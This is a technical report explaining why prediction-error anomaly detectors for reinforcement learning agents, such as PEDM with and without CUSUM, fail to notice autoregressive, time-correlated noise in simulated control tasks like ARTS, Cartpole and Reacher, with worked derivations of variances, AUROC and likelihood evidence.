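# Why anomaly detectors based on prediction error can miss time-correlated deviations in what an agent observes

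## How prediction-error detection works for an agent

A smudge on a robot's camera lens distorts every image slightly and in the same way. No single image looks broken, and the robot keeps acting on them. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) use the smudge as an example of a fault whose errors are correlated over time. They say most earlier tests of fault detectors for learning agents used either fresh random noise at each step or a constant change, such as altered gravity.

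A common way to detect anomalies in what an agent observes is to train a second model to predict the next observation and raise an alarm when the prediction is badly wrong. A camera that fails outright produces a large error at once, but it is much less clear that a smudge on the lens does. The questions are whether a deviation spread thinly over many timesteps affects the prediction error at all and, if not, what else in the data could reveal it. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, where researchers can introduce a fault at a known step.

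### The agent and what it observes

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The standard model of this process is a Markov decision process. At timestep t, the environment is in a state sₜ, the agent picks an action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. A transition function, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities.

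The agent learns about the state through its sensors, which deliver the observation oₜ. In the cart-and-pole task, an observation is a vector of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. One run of the task is called an episode, and the sequence of observations it produces is called the observation stream.

An ordinary trained agent does not flag strange observations. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can you trust your Agent?* that the algorithms return an action for any input, so an agent in a situation unlike its training fails silently. A separate detector is therefore needed to flag such situations.

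Faults can enter the loop in two places. A sensory anomaly, such as the smudge, changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works. A semantic anomaly changes the transition function. Under stronger gravity, for example, the same push on the cart leads to a different next state. Nasvytis and colleagues, who define the two types this way, note that one event can cause both. In a hailstorm, for instance, ice can disturb a self-driving car's camera images and also make the road slippery. Even a purely sensory anomaly can have physical results, because the agent chooses its actions from the corrupted readings.

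Researchers have disagreed about which of these a detector should target. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) reserved the term "out-of-distribution" for semantic anomalies, arguing that existing methods for sensor noise already carry over to most agents. They therefore designed their detector mainly to detect changed dynamics.

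### The four steps of the detector

The detector needs only records of normal operation. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, call the principle "anomaly detection via prediction error". With a simple threshold for the alarm, it runs like this:

1. Run the trained agent in its normal environment, record what happens, and fit a dynamics model to part of the record. The model learns to predict the next observation from earlier observations and, usually, the agent's action.
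2. During operation, use the model at each timestep to predict the next observation.
3. When that observation arrives, turn its distance from the prediction into an anomaly score. Danesh and Fern average the absolute differences; the 2023 detector of Haider's group starts from squared ones.
4. Compare the score with a threshold and raise an alarm if the score reaches it. The threshold comes from normal data that the model did not train on, because errors on its own training data would look too small.

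Suppose a cart moves 0.10 m per step and the dynamics model has learned this. On normal runs, sensor jitter keeps the absolute error under 0.03 m, so 0.03 m becomes the threshold. Then something knocks the position sensor, and from then on it reads 0.10 m too far. The error on that step is about 0.10 m, which exceeds the threshold and triggers the alarm. One step later the error is back to normal although the sensor is still wrong, because the model starts from the wrong reading and correctly adds 0.10 m to it.

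Let the same fault build up over five steps instead (numbers worked out here, with the jitter left out):

| Step | True position (m) | Reading (m) | Prediction from last reading (m) | Error (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.22 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 2.36 | 2.34 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 2.46 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 2.58 | 0.02 |

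The reading ends up exactly as wrong as it was after the knock, but no alarm has sounded. All five errors are positive, but a detector discards that information if it takes the absolute value or square of each error and compares each step with the threshold separately. Real dynamics models also make errors of their own, so the threshold has to be high enough to tolerate them, and the errors from a slow deviation can stay below it.

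### Correlated noise

To study such deviations, experimenters need one whose pattern in time they can control. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values: at lag 1 with the previous step, at lag 2 with the step before that. White noise has zero autocorrelation at every lag. Autoregressive (AR) noise, in its simplest form, follows the rule

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Each value keeps a fraction φ of the previous value and adds a new random shock ε. With φ = 0 the rule gives white noise. With φ close to 1 the values drift slowly and stay on one side of zero for long stretches, much as a smudge pushes readings in one direction. Nasvytis and colleagues also use a two-step version, Yₜ = φYₜ₋₂ + εₜ. This interleaves two unrelated series, one on the odd steps and one on the even steps, so neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

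Here are eight made-up numbers in two different orders:

- White: 0.5, −1.2, −0.3, 0.9, 1.2, −0.5, −0.9, 0.3
- Correlated: 0.3, 0.9, 1.2, 0.5, −0.3, −0.9, −1.2, −0.5

Both series have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.80. Their lag-1 autocorrelations, calculated for this report, are 0.03 and 0.72. They have the same marginal distribution (the distribution of single values regardless of order), so any test applied to one value at a time gives the same results for both.

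The spread of AR noise depends on φ as well as on the shocks. Each shock is independent of the past, so the variance of Yₜ is φ² times the variance of Yₜ₋₁ plus the variance of the shock. Once the series has settled down, Yₜ and Yₜ₋₁ have the same variance, and solving for it gives

marginal variance = shock variance / (1 − φ²)

This only works if φ lies between −1 and 1. Penn State's *Time Series Basics*, an online course text, gives the derivation and shows that values h steps apart have a correlation of φ^h.

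With φ = 0.95, the value Nasvytis and colleagues use in their illustrations, 1 − φ² is 0.0975, so the noise has about 10.3 times the variance of its shocks, and a value still has a correlation of 0.60 with the value ten steps earlier (calculated here). Raising φ from 0 to 0.95 without changing the shocks increases the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 3.2, so a detector could succeed just by registering bigger values. To change only the correlation over time, the experimenter has to shrink the shocks to 0.31 of their old size. Anyone who reports that "only the correlation changed" therefore has to specify whether the spread of the shocks or the spread of the noise stayed fixed.

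### Scores, delays and false alarms

In a typical test, the experimenter starts an anomaly at a random timestep, leaves it on until the episode ends, and labels every step before it normal and every step after it anomalous. The detector's performance is usually summarized by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous step higher than a random normal one. Scoring steps at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5. If three normal steps score 1, 2 and 3 and two anomalous steps score 2.5 and 4, the anomalous step scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

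According to their appendix, Nasvytis and colleagues report either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever is larger. A detector whose score drops during the anomaly therefore gets credit for the drop. No reported value can be below 0.5, and random guessing will average slightly above 0.5.

The AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but rather unhelpful to an operator who has to decide when to act. Detection time, the number of steps from the start of the deviation to the alarm, is closer to what the operator cares about. If no alarm comes, the experimenter records a maximum, such as the length of the episode, so an average near that maximum means the detector mostly missed the anomaly.

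Lowering the alarm threshold shortens detection time but causes more false alarms, so detection time should be reported with the false-alarm rate. Danesh and Fern measure the fraction of normal timesteps that have an alarm, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues aim for a given fraction of normal episodes with one. A 1% rate per timestep means about two false alarms in every 200-step episode, while a 1% rate per episode means that one normal episode in a hundred has a false alarm. Some false alarms come from the dynamics model itself. According to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), model errors typically rise late in a sequence, particularly near its end or when bodies make contact, and this trend alone can cause a detection.

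### Adding up the scores

An alarm rule need not treat each timestep separately. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal mean:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Here Aₜ is the anomaly score at step t and Ā is the mean score on normal data. The total starts at zero, never falls below zero, and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold τ. With Ā = 1.0 and τ = 1.0, five steps might go as follows (worked out here):

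| Step | Score Aₜ | Aₜ − Ā | Total Sₜ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | +0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | +0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 | +0.4 | 1.3 (alarm) |

A rule that waited for a single score above 1.5 would have stayed silent throughout.

Nasvytis and colleagues choose τ by running the sum over held-out normal episodes, recording the highest total in each, and taking the value that only a target fraction of episodes (1% in their case) exceeds. Their printed pseudocode lets the total go below zero during this calibration but not during operation. If their program does the same, τ comes out too low and the true false-alarm rate could be above 1%. Long runs are a more general problem because the increments average zero on normal data, so the total wanders and will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Danesh and Fern subtract a small extra amount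 at each step to keep the total down.

CUSUM only adds up the scores. If an anomaly changes neither the distribution of the scores nor their independence from step to step, the total behaves as it does on normal data, however long the anomaly lasts.

### Where the approach came from, and what an alarm is for

Early work on agents used uncertainty instead of prediction error. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) examined the agent's value network, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Its estimates should be less certain for states unlike those in its training data. They trained an agent on a 12-by-4 grid where it always started in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half, then tested it with the halves swapped. When the network had ten output heads, each trained on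 a different sample of the data, their estimates differed more in the swapped grid than in the original at every stage of training. A method that needs less computation, which randomly switches off neurons and measures how much the output varies, did not reliably distinguish the two grids.

This kind of signal measures how familiar a state is. Prediction error adds a check on whether the state follows from the previous one. In 2021, Danesh and Fern applied it to a set of standard control tasks, using a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier observations. In 2023, Haider's group published the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), which predicts only one step ahead because learned dynamics models predict well over short horizons and badly over long ones. This choice is sensible, but it limits the detector to checking one transition at a time. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution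 Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) belongs to the same line of work.

The response to an alarm depends on the application. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest handing control to a human supervisor, and an autonomous car could park at the side of the road. In the safety process that Haider and colleagues proposed in 2024, a fallback policy takes over, which in some systems can mean doing nothing. They also stress that an unfamiliar situation need not be harmful, so a very sensitive threshold can make the fallback interrupt an agent that was coping. If the alarm comes too late, the agent may fail before the fallback takes over. Danesh and Fern excluded from their tests any fault that quickly made the agent fall or crash, because such failures are trivial to detect and they wanted alarms that come before the crash.

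## A prediction-error detector facing pure noise

Much of the evidence on how prediction error responds to time-correlated noise comes from work on PEDM. Haider and colleagues built PEDM to detect when an agent's actions stop having their usual effects, and it does that well. But it fails completely on a stream of pure noise, which is simple enough that we can work out the reason by hand.

### How PEDM scores a transition

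PEDM's dynamics model is a neural network that takes the current state and action. For each number in the next state it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², so its prediction is a Gaussian distribution and not a single value. Training reduces the following loss, in which s is the value that actually came next:

loss = ½ ln σ² + (s − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term grows when the mean is far from the observed value, but less so if the variance is large. The first term penalizes a large variance. The network therefore ends up with a variance that matches the randomness in its data.

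A network can also be wrong because it was trained on too little data. To account for this, PEDM trains five networks, each with different random starting weights and its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Their predictions can therefore differ where data were scarce.

The anomaly score then takes three steps:

1. Draw 200 possible next states from each network's distribution, which gives 1,000 "particles".
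2. When the real next state arrives, compute each particle's squared error, averaged over the dimensions of the state.
3. Take the smallest of the 1,000 errors as the score.

Suppose the real next state is (1.0, 2.0) and there are only three particles, predicting (1.1, 2.1), (0.7, 2.0) and (1.0, 2.6). Their errors are 0.01, 0.045 and 0.18, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.01. One good prediction is enough for a transition to count as normal, however bad the others are. Haider and colleagues also tried the maximum, median and mean of the errors and found that the minimum worked best in all their scenarios.

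They also tried ignoring the real next state and scoring only how widely the particles spread. This gave AUROCs of 0.49 on Cartpole and 0.48 on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 for the minimum error. They guess that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in anomalous states. Most of the detector's performance comes from comparing its predictions with the real next state.

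### What PEDM detects well

The main tests changed the dynamics of four simulated control tasks. Haider and colleagues altered the mass of the agent's body, applied an outside force to it, or modified its actions by scaling them, shifting them or adding noise. "Minor" changes were about 1% of the original values and "severe" ones went up to 100%. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector and size of change | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
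| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEDM, severe | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours with actions, severe | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Danesh and Fern's recurrent detector, severe | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| PEDM, minor | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The nearest-neighbour method measures how far a transition is from the closest ones in the normal data. It ties with PEDM on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but does much worse on Cartpole. The Cartpole agent corrects even strong disturbances and stays in familiar states, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar states finds few. PEDM can still detect that a push on the cart did not have the predicted effect. The recurrent detector's results here may be less reliable, because Haider and colleagues could not reproduce its original results on its own benchmark.

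PEDM is close to chance on the minor changes. The PEDM paper treats this as tolerable because these changes reduce the agent's reward by at most 1%. It limits its scope to fully observable tasks without long-term dependencies and leaves anomalies that show up only over longer horizons to future research.

PEDM has performed well since then. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports a mean AUROC of 0.917 for it over six environments, the best of any detector outside the paper's own family. That average covers random sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the distribution of observations, and a stuck actuator, but not autoregressive noise.

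### The ARTS experiment

Nasvytis and colleagues designed their simplest test, ARTS (Autoregressive Time Series), to isolate correlation over time. At each step the agent receives a single number, which is pure noise. The underlying state stays constant, there is no reward, and the agent's actions don't affect what it observes next.

Every episode starts with white noise, which counts as normal. At a random step, at least five steps from either end of the episode, the noise becomes correlated and stays that way. In one version, each value depends on the previous value (1-step correlation), and in the other, it depends on the value two steps back (2-step correlation). According to Nasvytis and colleagues, this changes the correlation structure of the noise but not its magnitude.

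In ARTS, the noise is present from the start, and the switch changes only its order in time. Most earlier tests add noise to a clean stream, so a detector can succeed simply because noise has appeared.

PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 for 1-step correlation and 0.50 for 2-step correlation. The lowest value possible under that paper's scoring rule is 0.5. Nasvytis and colleagues also combined PEDM with CUSUM, calling the result PEDM+C. Its average detection time was 200.0 steps, the maximum, for both 1-step and 2-step correlation.

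The task was feasible, because DEXTER, the paper's own time-series detector, had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83 on it. OCD, a detector statisticians developed to find shifts in the mean of a data stream, had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses the same PEDM implementation and reports the same PEDM figures for noisy control tasks, but it does not include ARTS. The PEDM result on pure noise therefore comes from only one experiment, although one can also derive it.

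### Why the errors look normal

In white noise, the next value is independent of everything before it. Let the noise have mean 0 and variance v, and suppose a model predicts the value m. Its expected squared error is

v + m²

This is smallest at m = 0, whatever the last reading was. PEDM's loss leads to the same prediction, with a predicted variance of v. A well-trained model therefore predicts the mean at every step, and its prediction error is

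error = reading − 0 = reading

The model predicts 0 both before and after the switch to correlated noise, so the prediction error always equals the reading. If the noise is Gaussian and keeps its variance, each reading has the same distribution as before. About 4.6% of white-noise readings lie more than two standard deviations from zero, and so do about 4.6% of correlated readings in the long run. Any score that depends only on the size of the current error therefore has the same distribution before and after the switch, so its AUROC is 0.5.

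PEDM's score is the distance from a reading to the nearest of 1,000 particles, which is not quite the size of the error. In ARTS, those particles are themselves random draws from the white-noise distribution. They are densest near zero, so the nearest one is typically about 0.001 standard deviations from a reading there, about 0.01 from a reading two standard deviations out, and about 0.1 from a reading three standard deviations out (all calculated here). The score is therefore a somewhat noisy measure of how rare a single value is, and the switch does not make any value rarer.

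Haider and colleagues note that, with enough particles, the smallest error would approach zero even for anomalies. They did not have this problem in tasks whose states had 5 to 23 dimensions, but 1,000 particles are a lot for the single dimension of ARTS. Using the smallest error could therefore make PEDM less sensitive to a real change in the size of the readings. It cannot explain the failure here, because the mean or median error would also have the same distribution before and after the switch.

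A real network will not ignore the last reading completely. Suppose it predicts 3% of that reading instead of zero. With 1-step noise and φ = 0.95, consecutive readings are similar, so the errors shrink slightly after the switch. The AUROC of the error size falls to 0.49, which becomes 0.51 under the scoring rule. If the network predicts −3% of the reading, the errors grow slightly and the AUROC is also 0.51. With 2-step noise, neighbouring readings are uncorrelated, so neither prediction has any effect and the AUROC is 0.50 (worked out here). These values match the published figures, though a difference of 0.01 could just as well be chance.

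### Why memory does not help

The obvious remedy is to give the model memory, as in Danesh and Fern's recurrent network. A slow drift is easy to see in the last ten readings, so we might expect a model that receives all ten to respond to it.

But the model learns how to use those readings from normal data, where they don't help predict the next one. The best prediction is the mean, whether the model sees the last ten white-noise values or the last thousand, so training pushes the weight on every past value towards zero. The model therefore ignores past values after the switch, even though they now carry information.

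If anything, the anomaly makes the stream easier to predict. A model fitted to the correlated noise could predict each reading as φ times the previous one. With φ = 0.95, the standard deviation of its errors would be only 0.31 times that of the white noise. Unusually large errors are therefore the wrong signal to look for. A model that kept learning during operation might reveal the change through smaller errors, but PEDM stays fixed after training.

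In the version of ARTS with 1-step correlation, the relationship between a reading and the next one changes. PEDM receives both readings, so its input contains evidence of the anomaly, even though its prediction doesn't use it. In the version with 2-step correlation, two neighbouring readings are as independent as they were before the switch. No detector that looks at one transition at a time can find this anomaly, whatever score it uses, because the distribution of single transitions has not changed.

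### Why CUSUM does not help much either

CUSUM can detect an increase in the scores that is too small to trigger an alarm at any single step, but in ARTS the scores have the same mean before and after the switch.

Correlated noise also makes the scores dependent on each other, because a large error tends to follow another large error. For plain squared errors and φ = 0.95, the running total over a long stretch has about 19.5 times the variance it would have if the scores were independent, so it swings about 4.4 times as widely (calculated here). A CUSUM on squared errors would therefore cross its threshold more often than on white noise, even though there is no steady upward trend.

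PEDM+C seems to have gained nothing from this. With an average of 200.0 steps, it can have raised hardly any alarms. If the experiment used the minimum rule as published, that rule is a likely reason. It keeps the score close to zero for all but the rarest readings, so a long run of moderately large errors adds very little to the total.

Keeping the signs would preserve more of the evidence. Over a short span, correlated noise looks much like a shift in the mean, which probably explains how OCD reached 0.79 and 0.77 even though the long-run mean never changes. Part of its score may also arise because a running statistic that starts low tends to rise at first even on normal data, and in these tests the anomalous steps always come after the normal ones.

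### How much evidence the sequence contains

The whole sequence contains a lot of evidence, and we can calculate how much. The ideal test compares how probable each new reading is under white noise and under 1-step correlated noise with a known φ. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is the evidence that the reading adds. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

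If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, white noise gives the next reading a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Correlated noise gives it a mean of φYₜ₋₁ and a variance of 1 − φ². The evidence from reading Yₜ is therefore

−½ ln(1 − φ²) − (Yₜ − φYₜ₋₁)² / (2(1 − φ²)) + Yₜ²/2

When the noise really is correlated, the second term averages −½ and the third +½, so they cancel. What remains is

average evidence per step = −½ ln(1 − φ²)

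For φ = 0.95 this is 1.16 nats (calculated here), so each step multiplies the odds in favour of correlated noise by about 3.2 on a typical run. Starting from even odds, the test reaches 100 to 1 in about four steps, not counting the first correlated reading, which has no correlated predecessor. The 2-step version also gives 1.16 nats, but the test has to compare each reading with the one two steps earlier.

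Here is a made-up example with five readings:

| Reading | Evidence added (nats) | Odds for correlated noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1.1 | – | 1 to 1 |
| −0.9 | 1.46 | 4 to 1 |
| −1.2 | 1.27 | 15 to 1 |
| −0.8 | 0.89 | 38 to 1 |
| −1.0 | 1.37 | 148 to 1 |

All five readings are about one standard deviation from the mean, and roughly a third of white-noise readings are further out than that. A detector that checks the size of each error would therefore not raise an alarm. The noise is detectable because the readings are so close to each other.

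An operator would not know when the switch happens, so a practical test has to guard against false alarms at every step. One can run CUSUM on the evidence, adding up the nats and resetting the total to zero whenever it goes negative. On white noise, a total that starts at a given step has a probability of at most e⁻ʰ of ever reaching h. An episode has 200 possible starting steps, so a threshold of ln(200/0.01), or 9.9 nats, keeps false alarms below 1% of episodes. At 1.16 nats per step, the alarm would come after about nine steps by this report's calculation. DEXTER with CUSUM, which does not receive φ in advance, needed 19.8 steps on the same noise at the same target false-alarm rate.

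These numbers depend heavily on φ. The paper uses 0.95 for its illustrations, and the calculation assumes the experiment did too. With φ = 0.8, each step gives 0.51 nats of evidence, and reaching 100 to 1 takes about nine steps. With φ = 0.5, each step gives 0.14 nats, and reaching 100 to 1 takes 32 steps. PEDM's failure doesn't depend on φ, as long as the size of the noise stays the same.

### Did the noise really keep its size?

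Nasvytis and colleagues say that the noise's variance stayed the same at the switch, but they don't describe how they ensured this. According to their appendix, they generated the noise with the autoregressive process in statsmodels, a Python library, and they mention no rescaling. Such routines usually let the user set the size of the shocks, not the size of the resulting noise. With φ = 0.95, leaving the shocks unchanged would have raised the variance 10.3-fold.

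PEDM's own results make that unlikely. For Gaussian noise with mean zero, the AUROC of the error size depends only on r, the standard deviation after the switch divided by the one before:

AUROC = (2/π) arctan(r)

With r = 3.2 this gives 0.81. PEDM's nearest-particle score is noisier and would reach about 0.77 by a rough calculation. Both figures were calculated for this report, and both are far above the published 0.51 and 0.50.

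A strong correlation at constant magnitude fits both detectors' results, whereas a weak one could explain only the prediction-error detector's figures. With φ = 0.2 and unchanged shocks, the variance rises by only 4%, and scoring by error size gives an AUROC of 0.51. Each step would also provide only 0.02 nats of evidence, so DEXTER, which bases each score on the last ten readings, could hardly have reached 0.89.

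## Correlated noise in control tasks

The ARTS stream contains only noise, so its last reading is useless for predicting the next one. In a control task the last reading does help, because a cart that is 2 m along the track now will be close to 2 m a step later. A dynamics model therefore bases its prediction on that reading, and any noise in the reading carries over. When Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM on noisy control tasks, it mostly scored near chance but did well on one task with one kind of noise.

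### Where the noise enters

Both benchmarks in the tests generate a table of AR noise at the start of each episode, with one row for each number in the observation and one column for each timestep. The rows are independent, so the noise on a cart's position is unrelated to the noise on its velocity.

ARNO (Autoregressive Noised Observation) adds the noise to what the agent observes. The environment computes the true next state sₜ₊₁ as usual, and the agent then receives

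oₜ₊₁ = sₜ₊₁ + nₜ₊₁

where n is the noise. This is a sensory anomaly, similar to a camera glitch.

ARNS (Autoregressive Noised State) adds the noise to the state before the transition. If f is the environment's normal transition rule, the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ + nₜ, aₜ)

and the agent observes that state exactly. This is a semantic anomaly, because the noise changes where a given state and action lead. It also stays in the system. If the noise moves the cart 1 cm to the right, the cart really is 1 cm further right, and the next step starts from there.

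ARNO covers Cartpole, Reacher and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its free end upwards. ARNS covers only Cartpole and Reacher. On Acrobot, noise in the state tended to increase the agent's reward, perhaps because random jolts help a pendulum to swing up. That made it impossible to set the noise levels, which depend on how much reward the agent loses.

### How strong the noise is

To find the noise levels, Nasvytis and colleagues scaled the noise to the standard deviation of each number in the observation. They added white noise of various sizes and trained an agent at each size until its reward levelled off. They compared its average reward over 50 episodes with that of an agent trained without noise. Light noise reduces the agent's reward by about 1%, medium noise by about 25% and strong noise by about 50%.

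The agents in these tests have therefore adapted to white noise, which is part of normal operation. As in ARTS, the noise becomes correlated at a random step, but its magnitude is meant to stay the same.

The noise levels are defined by how much reward the agent loses, not by the size of the noise. An agent that copes well with noise loses a quarter of its reward only when the noise is large, so "medium" noise could be much larger on one task than on another, even relative to the normal spread of the readings.

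### PEDM's results

These are PEDM's AUROCs for each task, noise level and type of correlation:

| Benchmark and task | Light, 1-step | Light, 2-step | Medium, 1-step | Medium, 2-step | Strong, 1-step | Strong, 2-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARNO Cartpole | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| ARNO Acrobot | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ARNO Reacher | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
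| ARNS Cartpole | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| ARNS Reacher | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.59 on ARNO and 0.57 on ARNS. Nasvytis and colleagues had predicted that detectors based on prediction error would miss correlated anomalies, because such anomalies may affect the transitions only slightly. They take the results as confirmation.

PEDM's three ARNO Reacher results with 1-step noise are an exception. They range from 0.81 to 0.87, and without them its ARNO average would be 0.54 (calculated here). At the light noise level, PEDM beat DEXTER, which had the best score in the other 17 ARNO settings. But with 2-step noise at the same levels on Reacher, PEDM was at chance. Nasvytis and colleagues mention the exception but don't explain it. Aljaafari and colleagues report matching figures, but these are not an independent check.

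### What the last reading does to the error

A simplified example with one sensor, worked out for this report, suggests an explanation. Suppose the model passes a fraction J of the last reading into its prediction. With J = 1, it predicts that the next reading will equal the last one, apart from the effect of the action. With J = 0, its prediction doesn't depend on the last reading, as is the case for the ideal model in ARTS.

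On ARNO, the new reading contains the noise nₜ₊₁, and the prediction contains J times the old noise nₜ. The prediction error is the reading minus the prediction, so its noise part is

nₜ₊₁ − Jnₜ

Let the noise have variance s² and lag-1 autocorrelation ρ₁. The variance of the noise part is then

s²(1 + J² − 2Jρ₁)

White noise has ρ₁ = 0, so the variances of the two noise values add. When noise is strongly correlated from one step to the next, the two values are nearly equal, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of the noise. With J = 1, the variance of the difference is 2s² for white noise and 0.1s² for noise with ρ₁ = 0.95.

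The eight made-up values used earlier to illustrate autocorrelation show the effect. With J = 1, the noise part of each error is the difference between two neighbouring values. The mean square of these differences is 1.39 in the white order and 0.36 in the correlated order.

The anomaly therefore makes the prediction errors smaller, and a detector that flags large errors will score the faulty stream as more normal than fault-free data. The fault in the cart's knocked position sensor cancelled out in the same way.

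With 2-step noise, ρ₁ is zero, as in white noise, so the variance is still s²(1 + J²) for any J. This fits the values of 0.50 and 0.51 on Reacher.

The agent's reaction to the noise does not change the sketch much. A wrong reading can lead to a wrong action, but the model receives that action as an input and the environment carries out the same action. If the model has learned what actions do, the action's effect appears in both the prediction and the outcome, so it cancels in the prediction error.

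PEDM's nearest-particle score should fall along with the squared error, because the particles are densest around the predicted mean.

### When a drop counts as a detection

Because Nasvytis and colleagues use a two-sided test, which flips any AUROC below 0.5, their published figures do not show whether PEDM's scores rose or fell. The following table, calculated here for Gaussian errors with ρ₁ = 0.95, scores each step by the size of the noise part alone:

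| J | Variance with white or 2-step noise | Variance with 1-step noise | AUROC with 1-step noise | AUROC as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00s² | 0.10s² | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 1.25s² | 0.30s² | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.01s² | 0.82s² | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 1.00s² | 1.00s² | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the errors on Reacher fell, the published 0.84 means that a random anomalous step scored lower than a random normal one 84% of the time. A detector that raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold would then raise fewer alarms during the anomaly than before it.

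The 0.86 in the first row matches the Reacher figures only by coincidence. The state in Haider and colleagues' version of Reacher has 17 numbers, and PEDM averages the squared errors over all of them. If the error variance of every number had fallen by a factor of 20, the reported AUROC would be close to 1. The sketch predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

A drop in the prediction errors is still evidence of an anomaly, and an operator could set a second alarm for errors that stay too small for too long. But the operator would have to set it in advance and accept more false alarms. The two-sided AUROC, by contrast, uses whichever direction works better, which the experimenter can determine only after seeing which steps were anomalous.

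The two-sided rule can also give credit to a detector that has not responded to the anomaly at all. Haider and colleagues report the AUROC without this rule, and for minor disturbances on Cartpole their isolation forest, a method that looks for unusual states, got 0.23, which the rule would change to 0.77. They explain that the cart starts each episode with a short, distinctive movement before it settles down. Few states in the normal data resemble this movement, so the forest gave it high scores. Anomalous steps always come later in the episode, so they scored lower than many normal ones.

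Haider and colleagues report that PEDM's errors are also slightly higher at the start of an episode. Some of its Cartpole results between 0.5 and 0.6 could therefore come from this effect rather than from correlation. The effect can't explain the gap between 1-step and 2-step noise on Reacher, because episodes start the same way for both.

### Why Cartpole and Acrobot may differ

If smaller errors explain Reacher, they should appear on the other ARNO tasks too, unless J is small there. How much weight a model gives to a reading depends on how noisy its training data were. Take a quantity that stays constant during an episode but varies between episodes with variance V. For a model that receives only the last reading, the best value of J is

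J = V / (V + s²)

J is 0.8 when the standard deviation of the noise is half that of the quantity, and 0.1 when it is three times that of the quantity (calculated here).

Reacher has quantities of this kind. In common versions of the task, the observation includes the target's position, which doesn't change during the episode. The last reading is therefore a good predictor of the next one, and J should be fairly high unless the noise is very strong.

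A trained Cartpole agent keeps the pole close to upright, so the true angle stays near zero and a large reading is probably mostly noise. The best prediction is therefore near zero, whatever the last reading was. With J near 0, little of the old noise enters the prediction, so little of the new noise is canceled even when the two are correlated, and Cartpole behaves much like ARTS.

This is a guess, because the published results include neither J nor the size of the noise at each level. One could easily check it by slightly changing a single input of the trained model, keeping the action fixed, and measuring how far the prediction for the same sensor moves. The guess also doesn't explain why, in the Cartpole row, PEDM scored higher with light 2-step noise (0.62) than with light 1-step noise (0.55).

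Acrobot needs another explanation, since its links swing widely and the last reading should matter. Each prediction may depend heavily on several sensors at once. For example, the next angle depends on the current angle and the link's velocity. Noise in the velocity reading adds to the error in the predicted angle, and because the rows of the noise table are independent, nothing in the new angle reading cancels it. 1-step correlation shrinks only the part of the error that comes from a sensor's own last reading, so if that part is small, the AUROC stays near 0.5.

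On Reacher, PEDM's AUROC with 1-step noise rises with the noise level, from 0.81 to 0.84 to 0.87. The sketch is consistent with this rise but doesn't predict it, because stronger noise has two opposing effects. It makes up more of the total error, so a change in it is easier to detect among the model's other mistakes. But a model trained on stronger noise also gives less weight to the last reading, which lowers J and makes the change smaller.

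### Noise in the state itself

On ARNS the agent observes the current state exactly, so there is no old sensor noise for the prediction to pick up. The environment then adds nₜ and computes the next state. If J now stands for the fraction of a small change in the state that survives one transition, the noise part of the error is Jnₜ, with variance

J²s²

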